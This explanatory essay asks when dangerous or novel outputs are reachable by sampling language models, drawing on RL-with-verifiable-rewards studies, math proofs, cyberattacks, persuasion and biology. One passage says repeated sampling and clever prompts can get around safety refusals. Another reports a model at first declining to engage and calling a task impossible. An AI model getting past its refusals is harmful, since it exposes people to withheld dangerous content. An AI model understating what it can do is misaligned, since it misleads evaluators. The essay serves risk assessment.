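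If a prompt is written as an engineering paper from 2090, a model that imitates its training data well would produce science fiction, because every text in that data dated 2090 was written by someone guessing about the future. A user could instead leave out the date and imitate a real journal article, including test results and reviewers' comments. The model might then predict that a working design follows, but the prompt still wouldn't contain information about which designs work.

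## What reinforcement learning brings within reach and what it loses

Unlike a prompt, which affects one conversation, further training changes a model's probabilities in every conversation. Developers of reasoning models rely heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each one, and the training raises the probability of answers that pass and lowers that of answers that fail. Most of the problems come from mathematics and programming, because a computer can compare a final answer with a known one or run the code. Models trained this way succeed much more often on a single attempt than their base models do. Researchers disagree about whether they can also solve problems that were out of reach for the base models.

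### An answer has to appear before it can earn a reward

Reinforcement learning can't reward a correct answer that the model never writes. In one typical setup, from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), each training step draws eight answers to each of 128 problems, so a thousand steps produce about a million answers. If each answer had a 10⁻¹² chance of being correct, the chance of seeing even one correct answer in the whole run would be about one in a million.

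Once correct answers do appear, training can raise their probability enormously. Wu and colleagues work out an ideal version of the training for a single problem. It maximises

success rate − λ × (divergence from the base model)

where λ sets how strongly the training penalises change. The best solution multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/λ). If 1/λ is 23, a success rate of 10⁻¹² rises to about 1%. The divergence is then only about 0.2 nats, because the other 99% of answers keep their old proportions. A model can therefore look almost unchanged on average although one kind of output has become ten billion times more likely.

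In this ideal case, the probability of every correct answer rises by the same factor, and pass@k can't fall for any k. Real training has to find the correct answers by sampling, and it adjusts one set of weights for all problems, so improving performance on one problem can reduce it on another.

Shared weights can also help with problems the model has never solved. Take the earlier example of a design with 20 steps, where a model that gets each step right 10% of the time completes the design with probability 10⁻²⁰. Suppose training on easier problems, each needing only one or two of these steps, raises the success rate per step to 90%. The probability of completing the whole design then rises to 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, even if no complete design ever appeared during training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning works this way, assembling long chains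 of reasoning from sub-tasks the model can already solve. Such gains require easier problems that use the same steps.

### A lower bound on the search

Without such help, the search can be unavoidable. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove this for a simplified kind of model whose coverage is poor, meaning that it places little probability on good responses. They measure the shortfall with

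C = the largest value of ideal(y | x) ÷ base(y | x), over all prompts x and answers y

where "ideal" is the distribution with the best balance of reward and divergence. If the ideal model nearly always gives an answer that the base model gives once in a million attempts, C is about a million.

For rewards that vary by at most 1, the theorem says that a training algorithm that works on every problem of this kind must sometimes do one of two things. It must check at least an eighth of all possible answers, or draw a number of samples at least proportional to the smallest of

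C, e^(1/(2λ)) and e^(λ²d/2)

where d is the number of adjustable parameters. In the hard case behind the proof, there is one prompt and one hidden good answer. The algorithm can search blindly through the parameter settings, which takes a number of tries exponential in d, or it can draw about C answers from the base model until the good one turns up. Deliberate exploration can greatly reduce how many answers someone has to check, but it can't avoid this cost in samples.

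The theorem assumes that training can only reweight the base model's answers according to a fixed list of features, much as if it adjusted only the last layer of a network. It also assumes that the ideal distribution is among those training can reach this way, and that the algorithm learns an answer's features only by sampling that answer. The bound describes the worst case, so many real problems may be easier. The bound can also be much lower than C. For example, when C is a million and 1/λ is 20, the second of the three numbers is only about 22,000.

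Foster and colleagues also describe a way to reduce the computation required. If the algorithm can return to any partial answer and try other continuations, and the ideal distribution has a suitable token-by-token form, the amount of computation depends on the coverage of single tokens instead of whole answers. Checking a 20-step design one step at a time similarly reduces the work.

### Questions gained and lost

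Wu and colleagues tested what happens in practice by comparing trained models with their base models, question by question. A model's empirical support is the set of questions on which it produces at least one verified success within a stated number of samples. Each question then belongs to one of four groups:

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
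| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

The models had 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each mathematics question and 1,024 or 2,048 at each of most other questions, except for OLMo, which had 256. Losses outnumber gains in every row. If the training had no effect, some questions would still change groups by chance, but gains and losses would be about equal. ProRL's 48 gains and 175 losses are far more uneven than chance would produce.

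The model may still be able to solve a "lost" question. After 8,192 failed attempts, its success rate on that question is probably below 3.7 in 10,000. For some questions the rate may be only slightly below that, and for others it may have dropped to exactly zero, because the tests used top-p sampling at 0.95, which removes unlikely tokens.

ProRL is a small model that went through an unusually long course of reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues also gave an earlier version of it up to 16,384 attempts at puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated problems:

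| Task | Base, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Base, many attempts | ProRL, many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 12% | 96% | 100% (2,048) | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0% | 88% | 90% (4,096) | 100% |
| Boxnet, a planning task | 2% | 10% | 35% (16,384) | 49% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 100% (1,024) | 88% |
| Leg counting | 4% | 28% | 40% (1,024) | 30% |

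On hard graph colouring, training did not let the model solve any new questions within 2,048 attempts. But the base model needed between 512 and 1,024 attempts to match a single attempt by the ProRL model, so training brought a gain of 9 to 10 bits. On boxnet, 512 attempts by the ProRL model did about as well as 16,384 by the base model, a gain of 5 bits.

The result was the opposite for leg counting, which asks for the total number of legs in a group of animals. ProRL solved 30% of the questions whether it had two attempts or 1,024. The base model matched that at 128 attempts and continued to improve with more. ProRL is therefore better on this task when only a few attempts are possible, but the base model is better with a thousand attempts and a reliable verifier.

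Some of ProRL's advantage on these puzzles may come from formatting. ProRL had trained on Reasoning Gym, while the base model often wrote answers in a form the automatic checker would reject. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and made the checker more tolerant, but they still list better formatting as a possible cause of the gains.

Losses can also grow as training continues. In a separate run with a common method called DAPO, the researchers compared the model with its starting point on 675 olympiad problems, using 256 attempts each. After 30 training steps, the model solved 13 problems that the starting model had not, but failed on 22 that the starting model had solved. After 300 steps, it had gained 5 and lost 61.

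The trained models concentrate on fewer final answers. ProRL's average token entropy rose slightly, from 0.44 to 0.52 nats, while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66, so it wrote the same answers in more ways. Raising the temperature does not restore what training removed. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model when both were given many samples per problem.

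### Sharpening or new abilities

Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to produce solutions that its base model could already produce. They compared models with up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts at each. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, a base model could also solve nearly all the problems that its trained version solved.

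They also checked how likely the trained model's answers were under the base model. For two AIME problems, they used the base model to compute the perplexity, a measure based on average surprisal per token, of 16 answers from the trained model. These answers were about as likely under the base model as its own more typical answers.

An average over tokens can hide a rare idea, though. Suppose an answer of 5,000 tokens has a surprisal of 0.3 bits per token, or 1,500 bits in total. One idea that adds 40 bits would raise the average only to 0.308. The base model would need about a trillion times as many attempts to produce that idea, but the perplexity would rise by less than 1%.

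The ProRL researchers argue instead that base models match reinforcement-trained models only in areas where they were already thoroughly trained, and that long reinforcement learning can expand what a model can solve elsewhere. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) summarises their results as lasting expansion on some difficult programming tasks and some unfamiliar kinds of problem, with plateaus on others. Four of the eight ProRL researchers also worked on Wu and colleagues' study, which found more losses than gains for ProRL.

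Much of this disagreement depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if the base model couldn't solve the problem with any number of attempts. No training could meet this standard for a problem with a finite written answer under an unrestricted softmax, because the base model already gives that answer some probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even randomly sampled tokens would eventually produce the right reasoning, so they limit the number of attempts to around a thousand.

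Suppose training raises the probability of a correct answer from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻²:

| Attempts | Chance of success before training | Chance of success after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a trillion | 1% |
| 100 | 1 in 10 billion | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | almost 100% |
| 10 trillion | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Training doesn't change the model's support, the set of outputs with nonzero probability. It does raise the probability of the output by 33 bits, a factor of about 8.6 billion, which makes the output reachable in a realistic number of attempts. Someone limited to 10,000 attempts could correctly say that the model has gained an ability, while someone able to make ten trillion could correctly say that it has become more efficient.

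A small change can produce such a gain. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter base model answer 120 AIME problems. They replaced its token with the trained model's first choice wherever the two models preferred different tokens. Replacing about 4% of the tokens recovered 90.5% of the trained model's improvement in single-attempt accuracy. The first replacement was always the word "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that word, with no other replacements, recovered 35% of the improvement.

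Simple rules couldn't supply the other choices. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but when Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of position, its accuracy fell from 10% to 4.5%. Knowing where the two models disagreed wasn't enough either. When the base model began with "Alright" and then used its own first choice at those positions, its accuracy was 14.7%, versus 18.4% with the trained model's choices. Most of the gain after the opening word therefore came from the trained model's choice of tokens.

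With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems, the trained model 61.4% and the combination 67.5%. The combination's lead over the trained model is probably real, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues caution that these results don't prove that training creates reasoning the base model could never produce, since a finite number of attempts can't show everything a model can write.

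### Learning from other people's solutions

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate written solutions, so it can teach solutions that the model would hardly ever sample. Wu and colleagues compared it with DAPO, using the same 7-billion-parameter base model and the same collection of problems. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model solved at least as many questions as the base model on all six mathematics benchmarks, while the DAPO model solved fewer on four of them. On the Minerva benchmark:

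| Model | One attempt | 256 attempts | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 36.0% | 66.9% | 28 | 18 |
| DAPO | 40.8% | 55.2% | 12 | 34 |

The base model solved 63.2% with 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues similarly found that distillation, which trains a model on the reasoning of a stronger one, raised the success rate for every number of attempts they tested. In both cases, the new information came from whoever wrote the solutions, so neither method helps when nobody has a solution to imitate.

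*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that when a model never succeeds on a problem, it needs some outside structure before it can learn from rewards. A hint containing part of a solution could provide that structure. If a correct answer has a probability of one in 100,000, a 10-bit hint raises it to about 1%, and eight attempts then have about an 8% chance of earning a reward. The model can then start to learn, but someone has to know enough to write the hint.

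### Training that looks for rarer answers

Some training methods from 2026 reduce the losses without showing the model any solutions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through ordinary training. Some that the model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number stopped being solvable. When the training used only problems with no success in eight attempts, the model solved more problems than its base model did with 256 attempts. Training on problems that it already solved more often could make it worse. (A problem with a 5% success rate fails eight times in a row about two times in three, so many of the problems without a success were probably not far out of reach.)

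*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains a model only on answers that the checker has shown to be wrong. GRPO, a standard method, gave the highest accuracy with one attempt but fell below the base model with 512 attempts. The model trained only on wrong answers did better than the base model when given many attempts, and its lead grew with the number of attempts.

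Lowering the probability of a wrong answer leaves more for all the others, so the model doesn't settle on the few correct answers it found first. But this is a slow way to reach a very rare answer. To raise a correct answer from 10⁻¹² to 1% this way alone, training would have to remove all but about a ten-billionth of the wrong answers' probability.

The clearest gain comes from an artificial task in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), where ordinary solutions increasingly exceed the 256-token limit as problems get harder. For the hardest problems, even 1,024 attempts were not a practical way to get complete solutions from the base model, while the model trained with reinforcement learning found them reliably with 16. Training that only imitated the model's own successes improved faster at first, but reinforcement learning later overtook it, especially on the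 harder problems. The artificial task lets researchers inspect how the solutions change, but the result may not carry over to real mathematics or engineering.

### Lucky guesses and small models

Counting solved problems becomes unreliable when a model can guess the answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of solving any given problem in 256 attempts and a 99.97% chance in 8,192. Wu and colleagues report that, with 8,192 attempts, the base model solved 93.3% of the 2024 problems and the earlier version of ProRL solved 83.3%. Both did worse than random guessing would, so this comparison is very weak evidence about reasoning.

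Guessing also favours the base model, because its answers vary more. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, 16 attempts at a problem produced on average 9.4 different final answers from the base model and 8.0 from the trained one. Trained models may have "lost" some questions because they stopped making lucky guesses.

Lucky guesses probably don't explain all the losses. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had answered correctly, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. Programs are also much harder to guess than numerical answers, and on three sets of programming problems, the earlier version of ProRL gained 16 problems and lost 37.

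The models in the question-by-question comparison have 1 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest that Yue and colleagues tested has 32 billion. None of these studies covers the largest commercial models, which may explore better or have had far more training. Almost all the problems had known answers, and the base models had probably read many similar problems with their solutions. On an unsolved problem, the base model's success rate could be so low that training never produces a rewarded answer.

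## Which dangerous new outputs are out of reach

A chatbot might almost never write a particular dangerous text, either because its developer trained it to refuse or because the text would contain a solution nobody has found yet. The probability could be one in a billion in both cases, but repeated requests and clever prompts are much more likely to get past a refusal than to produce an undiscovered solution.

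### Withheld content and undiscovered solutions

If a model has learned a dangerous recipe from its training text, safety training makes the model less likely to output it but may not remove it. Repeated sampling alone can produce such content, as Angell and colleagues found when they drew 10,000 replies to each harmful request, and a good prompt can produce it much sooner. The recipe also exists outside the model, so the model mainly saves the user the time it would take to find and understand it.

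An undiscovered solution is not in the training text, and a model that never refuses may still fail to produce it. The model may lack a necessary fact, have all the facts but never combine them, or make a mistake in a long plan. If it succeeds, the harm could be greater than from a known solution, because nobody has prepared a defence.

Developers can test a version of the model without safety training to see whether refusals are the main obstacle. If that version also fails, the main obstacle is something else. Harmless unsolved problems also provide evidence. No developer trains a model to withhold the proof of a famous conjecture, so a failure to find one reflects the model's ability, the budget or the method.

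Once someone discovers and publishes a solution, later models can learn it from their training data. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page about a set of unsolved mathematics problems, suggests leaving out any problem that someone solved before a model's training data ends. If a published solution is dangerous, only refusals and restricted access would remain as safeguards, and the restrictions may not last. According to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*, the security agencies of five English-speaking countries warned in June 2026 that the hacking abilities AI companies were withholding would become broadly available within the year.

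### What makes a search succeed

Five properties largely decide whether someone can reach a new output:

- how many different outputs would succeed
- how often a single attempt succeeds
- whether the steps can be checked separately
- how fast and cheap the final test is
- how much of the answer the prompt must supply

The number of outputs that would work matters because their probabilities add up. For independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the average cost of one success is

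(cost of an attempt + cost of a test) ÷ p

If p is one in a million and each attempt costs one cent, a success costs $10,000 on average when testing is free and about $1 billion when each test costs $1,000. The model is equally capable in both cases. Checking each step separately can greatly reduce the number of attempts, as in the earlier example of a 20-step design.

| | Software attack | Persuasive message | Mathematical proof | Biological design |
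|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different outputs that would succeed | Often many, because large systems have many faults | Very many for a small effect | Many wordings, perhaps few ideas | Unknown |
| Success rate per attempt | High for the strongest models on some simulated networks | High for a small effect, unknown for an extreme one | Low on hard open problems, but rising fast | Unknown for new designs |
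| Separate checks on steps | Usually possible | Partly, through people's replies | Possible for every step | Rarely possible without a laboratory |
| Final test | Often fast and cheap | Slow, and needs many people | Fast and cheap | Slow and expensive |
| What the prompt must supply | A target and tools | An audience and an aim | The exact statement, sometimes an approach | Perhaps a principle or measurement that nobody has |

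Individual cases can differ from these typical ones. For example, an attacker may get only one chance at a real network because a failed attempt can alert the defenders.

### Runs that use tools

The strongest results in mathematics and hacking come from agents, models that use tools such as a command line over many steps. The result of each step becomes part of the prompt for the next, so a long agent run is not a series of independent samples from one prompt. In Epoch AI's tests, an agent could run programs, delegate work to other agents, take notes and consult 476,000 mathematics papers. It could also submit a proof to an automatic checker, learn why it failed and try again.

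The formula for repeated samples doesn't apply within a run, because a second day of work may be worth far more than the first if the agent has found a promising approach, or nothing if it is stuck. The formula does apply to whole runs that start afresh with the same model, tools, instructions and limits, where p is the success rate per run. It stops applying if the runs share notes, because they are then no longer independent.

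Agent runs can also be too long for the usual methods of measuring rare outputs. Testers mostly have to count successes, and a run can cost hundreds of dollars or more.

### Proofs, where a computer can check every step

Mathematics is the easiest of the four areas to search because a proof checker almost never accepts a wrong answer. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on 68 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Bloom chose them from 652 open problems for their difficulty and interest. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

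OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. By the rule of three, each of those four models had an average success rate below about 4.4%. This limit is weak, because at a success rate of 4% on every problem, each solution would cost about $7,500, which many organisations could afford. Across all attempts, including those outside the official test, the models reportedly solved five problems at a total cost of over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution.

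None of the 68 problems had a known solution in August 2026, but 17 had solutions by 29 October. Epoch AI counts solutions from anyone, human or AI, but many of these came from the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released in October.

We can't tell from the 17 solutions how often OpenAI's attempts fail. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* raised the same problem about an earlier announcement, in August. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but it did not disclose how many or what the failures cost. Most similar problems may be within reach if it solved ten out of twenty, but few are if it solved ten out of a thousand.

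Sometimes a result is out of reach only because nobody has asked for it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, notes that other models could solve some of Astra's ten problems once people knew which ones to try. Two of those models proved one of the results in an ordinary chat window. Choosing the right problem also supplies information, about 5 bits if one open problem in 30 is within a model's reach.

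Quanta Magazine describes an AI proof that used a branch of mathematics no one had successfully applied to the problem before, which counts against the idea that a model trained on human text can't go beyond what people have written. The mathematician Timothy Gowers reports that GPT-5.6 Pro twice solved a problem at its first attempt after he had spent considerable time on it, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. A solution that is hard for an expert to find can therefore still be a likely output for a model.

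The clearest case of a long chain with a check on every step is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean code. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof the next day, after several independent programs had checked it.

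Without a checker, there would be almost no hope of writing 17 million correct lines. If each line independently had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error, the probability that all of them were correct would be about one in 24 million. Lean identifies the faulty steps, so the author can repair them one at a time.

According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement and says he found a substitute for a technique that didn't carry over. He credits Claude, Anthropic's model, with the crucial steps after that. So an expert supplied part of the approach, and a novice with the same model might have failed.

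A user can know that a result is correct without understanding it. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports the mathematician James Maynard's observation that no human yet fully understands the proof. An attacker with a test as reliable as checking a proof could use a new weapon without understanding how it works.

### Attacks on networks and ciphers

Software attacks share many of the features that make proofs reachable. A command usually succeeds or fails within seconds, and the attacker can see which. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise completely. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer saved version of the model did so in 6 of 10 in May.

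With only ten attempts each, the difference between the two versions could be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals are 7% to 65% for the first and 26% to 88% for the second. Either way, the attack is well within reach, because even a 30% success rate gives a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

Long chains can protect a system for a while and then stop doing so quite suddenly. If all 32 steps had the same success rate, were independent and allowed no second tries, the chance of completing the chain would be:

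| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 4.3 billion |
| 80% | 1 in 1,300 |
| 90% | 3.4% |
| 96% | 27% |
| 98% | 52% |

A tester who ran the 80% model a hundred times would probably see no success and might conclude that the attack was out of reach. Raising the success rate per step to 96% would make it work more than a quarter of the time. (Real agents can retry some steps, so the change may be less sudden.)

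The simulated network tests whether a model can carry out a long attack, but not whether it can discover a new kind of attack. Cryptography, the design of codes that protect data, offers better evidence on discovery. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two new attacks that Claude Mythos Preview found, each for roughly $100,000. Neither attack affects systems in use.

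The first concerns an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that had survived two years of expert review. The model found the attack in about 60 hours. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸. The researcher who supervised the run was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on organising the project.

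The second is an attack on a version of AES, a widely used cipher, weakened to 7 of its 10 rounds of scrambling. It is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks, though still far too slow to carry out. At first the model didn't engage with the problem, writing that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". The researcher sent messages telling it to look for hard, original results but gave no cryptographic hints. The model produced the central idea three days after the last message.

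Anyone who stopped after the first runs would have concluded that no better attack was within reach, and the model would have said the same. One of the agents working on HAWK also rejected the crucial idea as infeasible before another agent made it work. A model's statement that something is impossible is therefore poor evidence that the model can't do it.

The HAWK attack was also much easier to check than the AES attack, because it runs on a computer and a tester can see whether it recovers the key. Nobody can run the AES attack, and two researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence in an idea that the model had developed in a week. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), an independent commentary by a cryptography blogger, calls the two results "very different in quality". A low price per discovery is less useful if experts then have to spend weeks checking each candidate.

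Later results came closer to breaking codes that people rely on, but did not break them. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published an algorithm that in theory speeds up attacks on some of the mathematics behind two new encryption standards. Anthropic said in a statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), that the method is dramatically slower than existing ones at real key sizes. It tried to extend the method into a practical attack and failed. Reviewers told NPR, in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), that the attack would need a quantum computer with many more atoms than the observable universe contains.

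A practical attack of this kind is out of reach by any reasonable measure, but that conclusion applies only to this algorithm. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in the type of mathematics both standards use.

The public record may also be incomplete. Two days later, US security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies did not name the systems, and it was unclear whether they meant Anthropic's results. They denied an immediate and widespread threat, although the National Security Agency spoke of a "significant threat" in a separate release (CBS News, *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*). Experts told Geller (2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*) that there was no evidence of AI cracking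 modern encryption. But a responsible company that found a practical attack would withhold it while others repaired their systems, so outsiders would probably see little evidence at first.

### Messages that change people's minds

A language model can persuade people without producing a rare output, because many different messages can succeed and the user only has to name an audience and an aim. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

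A threefold improvement is only 1.6 bits, but it can matter a great deal when a campaign reaches millions of people. Its operators don't need to find an extraordinary text if ordinary replies work slightly more often than a human's would and cost almost nothing.

Searching for an exceptionally persuasive message is much harder because the messages have to be tested on many people. A tester needs about 3,800 readers per message to distinguish one that persuades 3% of its readers from one that persuades 2%. Comparing a thousand messages at this precision takes nearly four million people, which is feasible for a large platform or an advertising campaign but not for a lone user. The audience may also change during the test, as people learn to recognise a tactic or stop reading.

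These experiments don't show that a model could write a text that persuades almost anyone to do something seriously harmful. Perhaps no such text exists, in which case the probability of producing one is zero for every model and every budget. Or extreme persuasion may depend on weeks of conversation with one person, and a test of single messages would miss it.

### Biology, where the test is slow

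A model can describe a biological design in seconds, but only laboratory work can show whether it behaves as described. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 designs a month, or 1,200 a year. If one design in a thousand works, the laboratory would find about one a year on average. If only one in a million works, the average wait would be over 800 years, however quickly the model wrote the designs.

Screening designs by computer first could shorten the wait. If a program accepted every working design and one in a thousand failing ones, about one in a thousand accepted designs would work, and the same laboratory would need about ten months. But researchers usually build such programs from past measurements, so their accuracy on designs unlike earlier ones is uncertain. A program may reject the rare working design or accept thousands of useless ones that share a flaw it misses.

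Laboratory skill is a further obstacle. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent weeks on laboratory tasks. One group could use the internet and language models from mid-2025, and the other could use only the internet. About 5% of the first group and 7% of the second completed the central sequence of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and the models are now more than a year old.

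The trial also used established procedures, so it measured whether a novice can carry out known work. It didn't test whether an expert with a newer model could design something new. That question is closer to one of Anthropic's safety thresholds, which covers help with novel chemical or biological weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups but had not crossed this threshold.

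Anthropic's assessment is useful evidence because the company can test a version of the model that outsiders can't use. But Anthropic also sells the model, sets the threshold and judges the results. It can't check its conclusion by having someone build and test a new weapon, so any such assessment depends on expert opinion and harmless substitutes. An independent group with the same access might reach a different conclusion.

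### The case for calling an output unreachable

Some outputs are effectively unreachable. If the best known method gives an output a surprisal of 100 bits, no realistic number of attempts will produce it. A developer who treats every nonzero probability as a threat can waste effort, because they can't decide what to guard against first. When outputs are slow to test, that adds protection whether or not the model refuses.

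Even a very capable model may be unable to produce a dangerous output that depends on unknown facts about the world. The correctness of a proof depends only on its premises and the rules of logic, so a model could in principle find the proof with enough computation. But a biological design may work only if it fits facts that nobody has measured. If it depends on 40 independent yes-or-no facts, and existing knowledge gives no clue about any of them, a guess has about a one in a trillion chance of getting them all right, and a more capable model can't improve those odds by thinking longer.

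Experiments can supply facts that reasoning alone can't. If a laboratory can check the 40 facts separately, 40 experiments are enough. A model can also help by inferring some of the facts from published data or by proposing a design that doesn't depend on them. The protection is strongest when nothing can be tested until the whole design is finished, each test is expensive, and a failure gives no clue about its cause.

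Whether an output is out of reach also depends on the user. A state laboratory may be able to test thousands of designs, while a lone novice can't reliably carry out one. An output can therefore be out of reach for almost everyone who uses a public chatbot but within reach of a few organisations. This gap between users is much smaller for persuasion and many software attacks.

### Why the verdict expires

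A finding that an output is unreachable applies to one model and one method, and can become outdated within months. In January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao estimated that only 1% to 2% of open Erdős problems were simple enough for AI tools to solve with minimal human help (The Decoder, *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*). He also thought moderately difficult ones might remain out of reach (The Decoder, *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*). By the end of October, a quarter of the 68 problems that Bloom had picked for their apparent difficulty had solutions.

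Scores rose even more on FrontierMath's Tier 4. In July 2025, when Tier 4 was the benchmark's hardest level, the best model solved about 5% of its problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%. Between those dates, Epoch AI corrected many of the problems and reduced the set from 50 to 43, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can hardly explain most of the increase.

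Language models probably improve faster at mathematics than in areas with slow tests, because automatic proof checkers can also provide rewards during training. Their progress in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to their progress in biological design. Biological design could still speed up if someone builds a more accurate prediction program or automates more of the laboratory, and neither requires a better language model. A published hint can also speed up progress suddenly.

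The most capable model is sometimes one that hasn't been released. Anthropic used unreleased models for its November work on encryption, and OpenAI announced Astra's first ten mathematical results before releasing it. An output that outside testers can't reach with any model available to them may therefore already be reachable with an unreleased one.

A verdict should therefore state the model, tools, budget, date and size of the margin. If a thousand independent runs produce no success, the surprisal of a success is at least about 8 bits, with 95% confidence. In the 32-step attack, raising the success rate per step from 80% to 96% lowers the surprisal of a success by about 8 bits, so a single improvement of that size could eliminate the margin.
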